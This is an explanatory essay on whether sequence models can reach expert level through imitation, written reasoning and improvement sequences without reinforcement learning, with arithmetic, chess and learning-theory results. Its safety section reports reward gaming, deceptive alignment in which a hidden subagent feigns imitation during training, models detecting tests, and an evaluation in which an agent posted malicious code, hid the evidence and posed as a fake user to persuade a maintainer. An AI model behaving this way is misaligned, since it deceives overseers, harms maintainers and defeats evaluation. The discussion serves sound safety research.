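# Getting expert-level behaviour from sequence models through written reasoning and improvement sequences, without reinforcement learning

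## The idea and the terms it needs

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from all the items before it. In a language model the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in a model of a game they can be moves. The model assigns a probability to every possible next item. To generate text or play a game, we sample an item from those probabilities, append it to the sequence and run the model again. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are neural networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers to make each prediction. One pass through these layers is called a forward pass, and the number of layers is the same however hard the question is.

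Such models imitate their training data, most of which comes from non-experts. Developers usually get past that limit in two stages. They first train a model on next-token prediction, then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces outputs, a numerical reward scores them, and a weight update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, credit this recipe with most of the recent advances in machine reasoning. Another approach uses only next-token prediction. The model writes down intermediate steps before it answers, and its training data include sequences in which successive attempts at a task improve. The question is how close these two changes can bring a model to expert level without RL.

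### What next-token training optimises

Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so that the data become as probable as possible under the model. For N training sequences, with x<sub>t</sub> as the item at position t, training minimises the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n} \log P_\theta\left(x^{(n)}_t \mid x^{(n)}_1,\dots,x^{(n)}_{t-1}\right)$$

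Nothing in this formula refers to whether an item is correct, wise or well played. Take one context in which item x comes next with frequency p(x), and let q(x) be the model's probability for it. The average loss there is −Σ p(x) log q(x), which is smallest when q equals p. The ideal predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies in the data, errors included. Suppose that seven people in ten who work out 983 × 43 write the right answer, 42,269, and the rest make assorted mistakes. The loss is lowest when the model gives 42,269 a probability of 0.7, and a model that samples from its own predictions will then be wrong three times in ten. A model that put all its probability on 42,269 would incur an infinite loss at the first wrong answer in the data. (Always choosing the likeliest answer would do better than sampling here, because the mistakes scatter. That trick fails wherever most of the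 crowd makes the same mistake.)

Predicting what people write is also a different skill from doing what they are trying to do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in passages of web text. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Models had passed humans at the training task while they were still well behind at writing code or answering questions.

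### Predicting a mixed crowd

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a predictor of whatever process produced its data, and a prompt as a condition on that process. If this is right, the skill a model shows should depend on whose work the prompt resembles. Chess allows a clean test of this, because players have numerical ratings and engines can grade each move.

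Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small transformers on the bare move lists of 16 million human games. A simple classifier given the larger model's internal activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% when given those of a network with random weights. So the model had learned to estimate skill, which helps in predicting the next move. Karvonen then had the model play the weakest setting of the Stockfish engine from positions reached by 20 random moves. It won 16.7% of these games, and 43.2% when Karvonen shifted its activations along a vector pointing from low skill to high skill. From the normal starting position, the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. A likely explanation is that random openings resemble the play of weak players,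 so the model went on to predict weak moves.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal states of Maia-2, a chess transformer that takes a player's rating as an input and predicts that player's move, including blunders. The study used positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones. Classifiers for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, identified those concepts from the model's internal states with about 96% accuracy at every setting. Retraining only the output layer raised best-move accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 therefore had the knowledge at low ratings, but the rating setting kept it from using that knowledge to choose a move. Because the training targets were moves that Maia-2 already found at its highest setting, the experiment recovered hidden ability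 but did not improve on the model's best play.

A similar but less tidy pattern appears in programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, describes a test in which three solved examples came before each of 158 programming problems. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies this as "unwanted imitation" because buggy code on the internet tends to precede more buggy code, so a good predictor continues with bugs.

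A prompt that looks like expert work can lead a sequence model to imitate the more expert writers in its training data. It isn't clear that such a prompt can do more than that, and for many problems the data contain no expert answer.

### One multiplication, three ways

Consider 983 × 43 again, with the model answering at once. In long multiplication from the right, the units column is 3 × 3 = 9. The tens column is 8 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 36, which gives the digit 6 and a carry of 3. The hundreds column is 9 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 59, and adding the carry makes 62, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 6. The thousands column is 9 × 4 = 36, and adding the carry makes 42. The middle digits depend on several pairs of input digits and on every carry to their right, and the model has one forward pass per token to work them out.

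Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, with only the answer as the target. Fewer than 1% of the answers were correct. The models learned the outer digits but never the middle ones, and a 12-layer model did no better than a 2-layer one. The researchers then added written steps to the training data and removed them a few at a time during training. By the end, the 2-layer model reached 100% accuracy with no written steps. The network was therefore able to compute the product without them, but training on answers alone had not taught it how. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, raised accuracy on the same task from 1% to 89% by putting a space between the digits, which gives the model an extra position to compute in before each digit. When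 their model wrote out its working, it reached 100% within 13,000 training steps.

With written steps, the working for 983 × 43 might run:

- 900 × 40 = 36,000
- 900 × 3 = 2,700
- 80 × 40 = 3,200
- 80 × 3 = 240
- 3 × 40 = 120
- 3 × 3 = 9
- total: 42,269

A chain of thought is a series of steps like these, which a model writes before its answer and can read back. Users found this technique early. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2020 forum thread in which GPT-3 does arithmetic this way. A trace is the full record of an attempt, including its steps, mistakes and corrections.

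Written steps do not guarantee a right answer. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) prints a trace in which a very small model got all six of these products right but gave the wrong total, 43,992. The format required the model to do the whole addition in one step, which was too big a step for it.

Now let that wrong total be the first of three drafts. The later two are invented for illustration.

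| Draft | What changes | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six correct products, added in one go | 43,992 | 1,723 |
| 2 | Adds in two groups: 36,000 + 2,700 + 3,200 = 41,900, and 240 + 120 + 9 = 379 | 42,279 | 10 |
| 3 | Corrects the second group to 369 | 42,269 | 0 |

An improvement sequence is training data in which successive attempts at the same task get better. The loss doesn't change, but to predict the third attempt well from the first two, a model has to find the mistake in the second.

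### Two hopes about generalisation

The case for written steps is that they let a model combine skills it already has. A model may never have seen 983 × 43, but it has seen 8 × 4, the rule for appending zeros, and many short additions. By writing down the steps, it can apply these skills in turn and reach an answer that wasn't in its training data. In *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research*, the blogger sevdeawesome (2024) explains that a model can likewise link facts that rarely appear together in training, if each fact often appears with the next one in the chain. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) gives an example from arithmetic, in which a model trained on additions of up to N digits could add numbers of N+1 digits when it wrote out its steps. This only works if the model already has the component skills.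 The result also depends on whose reasoning the model imitates, since Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model writing out its reasoning is still predicting some reasoner. If it imitates a careless student's working, it will get the answer that student would get.

A bolder hope for improvement sequences is that they will let a model extrapolate. A model that has learned how to improve on the last attempt might keep improving past the best attempt in its data. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe the idea in general terms in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a policy improvement operator is any procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. They argue that if the training sequences are long enough to show a policy improving, the model can predict them accurately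 only by working out both the current policy from what it has read and the improved policy that comes next. The model would then have learned the operator as well as the policies.

Minimising the loss does not guarantee that a model will learn to produce drafts better than any in the data. Suppose every sequence ends with a draft about as good as draft 2. The model could learn that each draft fixes an error in the last, or that drafts improve until they are about that good. Both rules fit the data equally well and differ only in what they predict after the best draft, where there is no data. Experiments are needed to find out which rule a model learns.

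Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, raises a deeper objection. A learner that improves over millions of steps changes its weights along the way. An imitator with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations alone, which Byrnes thinks is impossible in practice. Commenters answered that a model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model whose training data contain no linear algebra is given a linear algebra textbook. Because every forward pass starts from the same weights, Byrnes argued, the book would be gibberish to the model, and any notes it added would be gibberish too. Nobody has run that experiment. The objection hardly applies to the three drafts above, because a model that can add already has the concepts it needs to correct a sum. It is a much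 stronger objection to the hope that a model could imitate its way through years of learning in a new field.

### Terms for the ways of training

Behaviour cloning is supervised training to copy a demonstrator's actions. It uses the log-likelihood loss given earlier, with actions in place of tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is much the same, but it further trains an existing model to raise the probability of given target outputs. For example, SFT on a teacher's worked solution to 983 × 43 makes every token of that solution more likely. Explicit RL doesn't need a worked solution. The model writes its own attempts, a verifier checks them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the reward. A verifier is any program, model or person that checks whether an output is correct, and a calculator is enough to check this multiplication.

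Training data are on-policy if they come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from a person, another model or an older version of the model. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* calls SFT on expert demonstrations "inherently off-policy" and proposes an on-policy alternative, in which the model, given a demonstration, teaches the same model without one. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs or probabilities of another. The method also shows that on-policy training does not need a reward.

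The distinction matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it encounters in use. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* notes that a single mistake by an imitator can lead to completely different events. If the demonstrator's sums are all correct, a model that makes a mistake in the fourth line has to continue from text unlike any it trained on. Improvement sequences might help because they contain mistakes and show what to do about them.

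### Three grades of "without RL"

"Without explicit RL" covers practices that differ considerably in how much a reward contributed at some stage. They fall into three grades.

1. Pure imitation of fixed data. No score decides what goes into the data or how much each item counts, and no RL-trained system wrote it. A pile of students' worked multiplications, right and wrong, would qualify.
2. Imitation of data that a score has filtered or weighted. The standard case is filtered self-training: sample many answers from a model, keep those that pass a check, and fine-tune on them. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* reports models that went from 10-digit to 100-digit addition by training on their own solutions, in some cases after filtering. Labelling data by quality and then asking for the top label, one of the remedies in the Codex paper,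 also belongs here.
3. Imitation of data whose producer learned by RL. The imitator's own loss contains no reward, but RL found the behaviour that it copies. Algorithm distillation, the method of Laskin and colleagues, is of this kind, because it trains on the learning histories of RL agents. So is SFT on solutions from a reasoning model that went through RL.

Grade 2 is hard to separate from RL, since fine-tuning on a model's own successes can follow the same gradient as a simple RL method. A model's behaviour also doesn't show whether it was trained with RL. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) train language models to revise their earlier attempts, much as in the three drafts, but they use RL, so their method falls outside all three grades. Grade 1 is not clear-cut either, because text from the internet may well include the output of RL-trained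 chatbots. Hubinger and colleagues worry about models that predict the output of other AI systems without their users' knowledge.

A success at grade 3 is evidence that imitation can pass on what RL discovered, but not that RL was unnecessary. Evidence for that has to come from grade 1 or, with more caution, grade 2. The following sections therefore give the grade of each result, using the higher number where two grades fit.

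## The safety case for avoiding reinforcement learning, and the replies

Much of the interest in doing without RL comes from people who worry about the safety of advanced AI. Their argument starts from what RL optimises. For a problem x and an output y, which includes any written steps, RL maximises the average reward

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}P_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

where R(y) is the reward. Suppose that a calculator checks the final number for 983 × 43 and nothing else. Every output that ends in 42,269 then earns the same reward, whether the lines above it are a clear long multiplication or a string of odd symbols that happens to help the network. If the model finds a way to tamper with the check, that earns full reward too.

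RL can teach a model to exploit flaws in the checks used to score it, and to write reasoning that no longer means what it appears to mean. Advocates of imitation argue that training a model to copy human reasoning gives it no incentive to do either. They say such a model reasons in text that people can read and behaves much as people do.

### Reasoning that people can read

Nadav Brandes (2024) argued against RL on safety grounds in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, three months after OpenAI described o1, a model that learned through RL to reason at length before answering. Brandes does not object to large systems built from many calls to a language model, because each call is only meant to produce a good next token and people can read the text passed between calls. In Brandes's view, a model that mimics humans is under little pressure to surpass them, and it has no reason to lie strategically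 if nobody has trained it to plan ahead. Brandes argues that rewarding solved problems encourages planning and means that human level is no longer a natural stopping point. The written steps may also come to carry information that only the model can use, even if a rule forces them to look like ordinary logic.

Brandes objects only to "open-ended RL", which aims to make a model more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is acceptable on this view because it mostly teaches the model to use what it already knows to help people.

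Abram Demski's *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) argues that RL might make a chain of thought harder to interpret. When GPT-4 reasons step by step, it processes its own working in the same way as a user's message, and nobody has trained it to prompt itself cleverly. If the steps improve the answer, the improvement probably comes from what the words mean. The training behind o1 rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, which might be better reasoning or a private language that works on the network for reasons no reader could see. Demski admits that even GPT-4 offers only a weak guarantee, since much computation happens inside the network at every step.

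Demski also worries about goals. If someone asks GPT-4 for a plan to eliminate cancer, it does not treat the extermination of all life as a success. It has learned a rough version of human concepts from human text. Demski thinks this rough version is good enough for a lot of useful work but would fail under strong optimisation. The more developers rely on RL, the closer they come to having to specify human values exactly.

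Several readers shared the concern about hidden reasoning but saw it as a reason to favour RL. One told Brandes that chain of thought gets more capability out of the same base model, so less of the work happens inside the network. For the same overall capability, this reader preferred a weak text generator with RL-trained reasoning to a strong one that does everything internally. Another reader objected that the written steps are only a projection of the underlying reasoning, which is still opaque.

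Brandes replied that a developer can have a model write out its steps without training it with RL. The reader who preferred RL-trained reasoning conceded part of this, and agreed that applying RL to a particular model probably makes that model riskier. But the reader expected that developers who gave up RL would need more powerful networks to make up for weaker written reasoning. This part of the dispute depends on a factual question, which is how much reasoning ability imitation can supply. If it can supply enough, developers can use written reasoning without RL and won't need more powerful networks to compensate.

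A commenter on Demski's post ranked four designs from safest to least safe:

1. pretrained models with a little RLHF and a lot of surrounding software
2. models trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep the chains honest, such as rewording them during training so that they cannot carry a hidden code
3. the same models without those measures, so that the chains drift into a specialised jargon
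4. models that pass their reasoning along internally and need no written steps

The commenter expected the designs to rank in exactly the opposite order on capability, and hoped that enough research on honest chains of thought would let developers keep using the second design for some time. Demski agreed that the research was important. Demski later remarked that people could already see o1 scheming to deceive, and someone asked whether being able to see it wasn't a reason for optimism about reasoning models.

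### What a good imitator would not do

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, base their safety argument on closeness to human behaviour, not on readable text. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

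One critic of the paper, who agreed with its conclusion, thought this argument confused ability with willingness. Nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, and there are no data on what people would do with that much power. The critic expected imitators to be safe mainly because they would not be very powerful. This defence is a problem for anyone who wants imitation to reach expert level, because it weakens as imitators become more capable.

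A theorem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* gives the idea some formal support. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the theorem puts an upper bound on its probability when the imitator acts instead. The imitator can query the demonstrator about what to do, although it needs to do so less and less often. An ordinary language model writing a long solution has no demonstrator to query, so the bound does not directly apply to it.

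Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that imitators could still be dangerous. They give the most space to deceptive alignment, an argument they adapt from a 2019 paper on learned optimisation by Hubinger and colleagues.

1. Training a network to imitate people might produce a subagent inside it, which has a goal of its own.
2. The subagent works out that it is in training and that any departure from human behaviour will lead to a change in its parameters.
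3. To protect its goal, it has the network imitate people perfectly for as long as training lasts.
4. After deployment, it uses the network's outputs to pursue its goal.

During training such a network would behave exactly like an honest imitator, so the loss could not tell them apart.

Cohen and Hutter first note that the examples in the 2019 paper involve RL agents. They then dispute the second step, arguing that a subagent inside an imitator exists only because it helps produce accurate predictions, and that its job ends once the prediction is made. It doesn't need to believe in a world that persists beyond the next parameter update, or to identify itself with a program running on a computer on Earth.

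They also doubt that the subagent could protect itself. Some other part of the network must already compute what a human would do, and during training all the subagent does is approve the result every time. Gradient descent would tend to replace the subagent with a constant, or use its parameters to improve predictions. If the subagent shares its parameters with the part that imitates people, they expect its separate abilities to fade through disuse. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music and then trains only on pictures.

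This is a good argument against a subagent that adds nothing to prediction. It is weaker against dangerous behaviour that helps prediction, because human text contains a lot of deception and a good imitator must be able to reproduce it. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the argument about parameters is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture.

Their conclusion draws a sharp contrast with RL agents that plan over long periods, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. A common compromise is to use RL but penalise the model for straying from an imitator, using the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted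 policy. An uncertain predictor leaves some probability on actions that the trusted policy would never take. If it gives a harmful action a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that always takes that action incurs a penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9, however much harm results. A large enough reward will outweigh that penalty. An imitator that is safe when it acts alone may therefore still fail to keep an RL agent safe.

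### Christiano's route and the dispute over RL

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, has defended readable steps without rejecting RL. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he calls agents based on chain of thought and decomposition "the most plausible approach" to turning subhuman systems into trusted superhuman ones. Decomposition splits a task into parts that people can understand, with a language model doing each part. Every step then uses a guess about what humans would approve of, and nobody has to define a measurable goal that a model could game. The individual models can also be weaker for the same overall ability, which Christiano thinks makes deceptive alignment less likely.

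In the comments, a critic asked why this didn't mean using only chain of thought and decomposition, without RL. Christiano doubted that human-level AI with chain of thought would be competitive enough. The obvious next step is to distil the improved behaviour back into the model, so that it can do at once what previously took many steps. Imitation could do this, but Christiano expected it to impair performance. The alternative was process-based RL, in which an overseer scores each action on its apparent merits, without waiting for its results. Christiano thought this had about the same risks as imitation, and guessed that it would cut the chance of a fatal competitive disadvantage by 30%.

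The critic accepted that this kind of RL was fairly safe, but still thought changing the objective was more likely to cause trouble than enlarging the imitator. Christiano considered size the greater danger. He also doubted that "no RL" was a useful distinction, because developers can get a model to game a score without RL, for example by having it predict which actions would score well or by filtered self-training. On that view, the safety case applies fully to grade 1 and less clearly to grade 2. It is weakest at grade 3, where an imitator might copy habits that RL produced in its teacher.

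Another commenter on the same post predicted that the field would turn to end-to-end RL on complicated tasks and away from transparent decomposition. The prediction about RL was right, and gaming has become a practical problem. In 2023 Christiano thought language model agents might become as useful as humans before serious reward gaming appeared. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, reports that by November 2026 Christiano was warning a Toronto audience that models learn to get high scores rather than to help people, and are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. It then hid the evidence and created a second identity, which posed as a user of the product, to persuade the human maintainer that the request was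 reasonable.

The case shows how far an agent may go to complete a task, but it doesn't separate the effects of RL from those of imitation. Claude's training included both, and a model can learn about fake identities from human text. The warning also covers RLHF, which Brandes had exempted. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports from the same lectures that models can detect a test and adjust to what they infer the evaluator wants. If so, good behaviour under test is weak evidence of safety for any capable model, however it was trained. Better graders are only a partial remedy. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month, Christiano expected them to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

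### Whether imitation is enough, and whether it is safe

Steven Byrnes has argued since about 2020 that powerful capabilities will need RL. If he is right, a plan to avoid RL is effectively a plan not to build powerful AI. In a 2025 forum exchange, he gave the example of an AI that invents a new kind of business, founds the company and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Nobody can collect demonstrations of a business idea that no one has had. Jeff Bezos founded Amazon without training on records of other founders' thoughts, and Byrnes believes human brains do such things through a form of RL.

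Byrnes's opponent proposed replacing any RL reward with quality labels on a large collection of attempts, a grade 2 method. The opponent expected this to match RL while keeping the model within its training distribution. But the method needs a collection that already contains good attempts, and Byrnes argued that none exists for new problems. Byrnes also posed the challenge of playing a newly invented chess variant better than any human, which seemed to require RL. Another participant pointed out that an old chess engine with edited rules would do it, and Byrnes withdrew the example. That engine uses search, though, so it doesn't show that imitation would have been enough. Improvement sequences might get around the lack of expert data, although Byrnes doubts that a model can learn to learn by imitation.

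Imitation isn't automatically safe either. Ordinary SFT on deliberately insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that RL on reasoning models can produce the same effect. Screening the data may not be enough, because Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Even fine-tuning on long reasoning traces can weaken a model's existing safety training.

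The safety case therefore depends on two empirical claims. The first is that imitation, with written steps and improvement sequences, can reach expert level. If it can't, developers who want expert systems will keep using RL whatever its risks. The second is that an imitator remains safe at that level. These claims may conflict, because Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes a model that is hard to tell apart from a human, and a model that learned from improvement sequences to go beyond every attempt in its data would no longer have a human to resemble.

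## Theorems on what written steps make possible

The safety case depends on how much reasoning ability imitation can supply. Theorists have partly answered this question with proofs about simplified models. Written steps greatly extend what a model can compute. A learner that sees the steps can also learn with less computing time, and often with fewer examples, than one that sees only answers. These results hold under conditions that real training data often fail to meet.

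### Computing with a fixed number of layers

Each layer of a transformer can use only the results of earlier layers. The model can do a great deal of work in parallel, but a calculation in which every step needs the previous result can have no more steps than the model has layers. Written tokens remove this limit because each one adds a forward pass, so T written tokens allow about T more steps in sequence.

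Suppose a prompt lists a series of shuffles of five cups and asks where each cup ends up. The order of the shuffles matters, so counting them is not enough. Theorists conjecture that no model with a fixed number of layers can solve this for lists of every length without writing intermediate steps. A model that writes down the arrangement after each shuffle only has to apply one shuffle at a time.

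Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of written steps. They express it in complexity classes, which group problems by the resources that a solution takes. For an input of length n:

- With no steps, a transformer can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. A circuit can solve these with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates (at most some fixed power of n), where a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs.
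- With about log n steps, it stays within L, the problems that a computer can solve with a working memory that grows only as fast as log n. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which so few steps help.
- With about n steps, it can recognise every regular language, which means every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can detect in one reading. The cup problem is of this kind.
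- With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The positive results come from a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token per machine step. The construction needs small changes to the usual architecture, but the upper limits hold with or without them. The claim that written steps add power depends on standard conjectures, such as that TC<sup>0</sup> does not contain all of P. A polynomial number of steps can still be far too many to run on a large model.

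Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied models that round every number to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Without steps, these models can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup>, which is TC<sup>0</sup> without the majority gates. With T steps, they can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. A polynomial number of steps is therefore enough to solve every problem in P/poly, a class that contains P and allows a different circuit for each input length. The researchers also trained transformers on three tasks that seem to need serial work, including composing permutations, as in the cup problem. A few layers were enough when the models used steps, but without steps they needed many layers or failed.

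*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer that writes its steps can carry out dynamic programming, a method that splits a large problem into small overlapping ones, solves them in order and reuses the answers.

Each step can be very simple. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, replaced the transformer with one neuron, which takes a weighted sum of recent tokens and writes 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. After a fixed re-encoding of the input, this neuron can reproduce any circuit of s such gates by writing on the order of s² tokens, however many layers the circuit has. It can therefore simulate any program that runs in polynomial time. The neuron applies the same weights at every step, but each gate in the circuit has its own, so the researchers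 placed the circuit's weights at positions where no two pairs are the same distance apart. This keeps the weights for one gate from interfering with another. They also trained a similar single neuron on written traces of an image classifier's internal activations, and it agreed with the classifier on about 99% of test images.

With enough written steps, even a tiny model can represent almost any practical computation, though that doesn't mean training will find the right weights.

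### Parity in one step and in many

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 if it contains an even number. The string 1 0 1 1 0 1 has four ones, so its parity is 0. A model that answers at once has to take all six bits into account together. A model that writes a running parity has a much easier job, because it only has to flip the last value when the next bit is 1 and copy it when the next bit is 0:

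| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We can ask whether a model can represent the solution, whether a small number of examples is enough to identify it, and whether a learner can find it in a feasible time. These questions have different answers for parity without written steps.

A shallow transformer can represent parity by averaging the input bits and computing the parity from their average, as long as its numerical precision grows slowly with input length.

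A small number of examples is also enough. Suppose the learner knows only that the answer is the parity of some subset of 50 bits. There are 2<sup>50</sup> subsets, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. Every wrong subset gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the wrong subsets that remain. After 60 examples, the right subset is almost certainly the only one left.

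Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, can quickly find the right 50 bits if the examples contain no errors. But neural networks learn by gradient descent, which improves a model through many small changes, and researchers believe it needs exponentially many steps for this problem. A model that uses 49 of the 50 bits still does no better than a coin toss, so getting closer to the solution does not reduce the loss. If the training data include the running parity, each token depends on only one earlier token and one bit, and gradient descent learns the rule easily. The multiplication models of Bai, Pres and colleagues had a similar problem when trained on answers alone.

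### How many examples a learner needs

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a framework for studying these questions for any task. It starts with a base class, a set of possible next-token rules. One rule in the class, unknown to the learner, generates the data. The rule is applied T times, first to the prompt and then each time to the longer string, and each application appends one token. The last token is the answer. The learner sees only prompts and answers under end-to-end supervision, but all T tokens under chain-of-thought supervision. In both cases, it has to predict the answer to a new prompt.

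The number of examples depends on how flexible the class is. When tokens are 0 or 1, the usual measure is the VC dimension, D. This is the largest number of inputs to which the rules in the class can assign every possible combination of outputs. Suppose that the learner may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of prompts. Leaving out constants, factors of log(1/ε) and a term for the chance of an unlucky sample, the number of examples that suffices is

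$$m_{\text{answers}}\approx\frac{T\,D}{\varepsilon},\qquad m_{\text{traces}}\approx\frac{D\log T}{\varepsilon}$$

For 1,000 steps, T is 1,000 and log T is about 7. This difference between learning from answers and learning from traces comes from counting the ways a class can behave on the training data. A set of m traces contains mT next-token examples, on which a class of dimension D can behave in at most about (mT/D)<sup>D</sup> ways. The number of traces needed grows with the logarithm of this count, and T contributes only D log T to that logarithm. If the learner sees only answers, the hidden tokens could form any of about 2<sup>T</sup> strings for each prompt, so m2<sup>T</sup> replaces mT and D log T becomes TD. For some classes the learner does need a number of answers proportional to T, so a better proof could not remove this dependence in general.

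Three results from 2026 removed the remaining log T. In April, *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proved that for any class of finite VC dimension, the number of traces needed does not grow with T. However, the bound includes another factor that can be exponentially larger than D. The paper also showed that with answers alone, almost any rate of growth between constant and linear in T occurs for some class.

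*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, July 2026) removed the extra factor. For two-valued tokens, about D/ε traces are enough, the same number needed to learn to predict a single token, and no method can do better in general. A trace counts as wrong if even one token is wrong, so the bound already allows for errors that compound along the chain.

Li's learner is impractically slow because it has to build a graph of all the traces that the class could produce, and rebuild it for each new prompt. In November, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) reached the same rate for two-valued tokens with a simple method in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*. They train several predictors on random resamples of the data and let them vote on each token. Individual predictors may fail at different steps, but the vote is right wherever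 most of them are right. The number of predictors grows only with log T. Developers normally train a single predictor, and one that fits all the training traces can still need log T times as many examples.

The framework also covers long computations by short programs. Joshi and colleagues constructed a base class that contains every Turing machine with S internal states. The number of traces a learner needs depends on S, which corresponds to the program's length, and not on its running time. Training time grows only polynomially with the program's running time.

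These results are all for rules that always write the same token in the same context, but language models usually sample their tokens. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) studied rules that assign probabilities to tokens, so a trace shows only one of many random paths. In the worst case, length matters again, because reaching an error of ε from traces of T steps takes about as many examples as learning a single step to an error of ε/T. Traces still have an advantage in the more natural case of a logistic rule that looks at the last d tokens. With d² steps, about d/ε traces are enough, compared with about d²/ε answers alone.

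### The time it takes to learn from answers

For threshold rules like the single neuron, finding a rule that fits a set of traces is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. Joshi and colleagues proved that if standard cryptographic problems such as inverting RSA encryption are hard, no algorithm can learn the same rules from answers alone in polynomial time. Threshold rules with enough steps can simulate circuits, including circuits that decrypt messages. Anyone with a public key can encrypt as many messages as they like to produce pairs of encrypted texts and answers, so an algorithm that learned to decrypt from such pairs would break the cipher.

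Magen and colleagues showed that a weaker assumption is enough: that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends the impossibility to learners that receive their examples one at a time, under an assumption like that of Joshi and colleagues. For logistic rules, Doron-Arad and colleagues based the same conclusion on the difficulty of learning parity from examples with some wrong labels, where Gaussian elimination no longer works.

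The theorems show the benefit of having traces, but they give no reason to prefer RL to imitation. An RL algorithm that starts without traces, and whose reward depends only on the final answer, has the same information as any other answers-only learner and faces the same barrier. The theorems are also worst-case results, so a particular useful task may still be easy to learn from answers alone.

### What a trace is worth

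Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, quantify how much more a learner gains from one trace than from one answer. If a wrong rule gives the wrong answer on 1% of prompts, a learner that sees only answers will need about 100 examples to catch it. But the rule's trace may differ from the right one on half of all prompts, even where the answers agree, and then a learner that sees traces will probably catch it within two or three examples.

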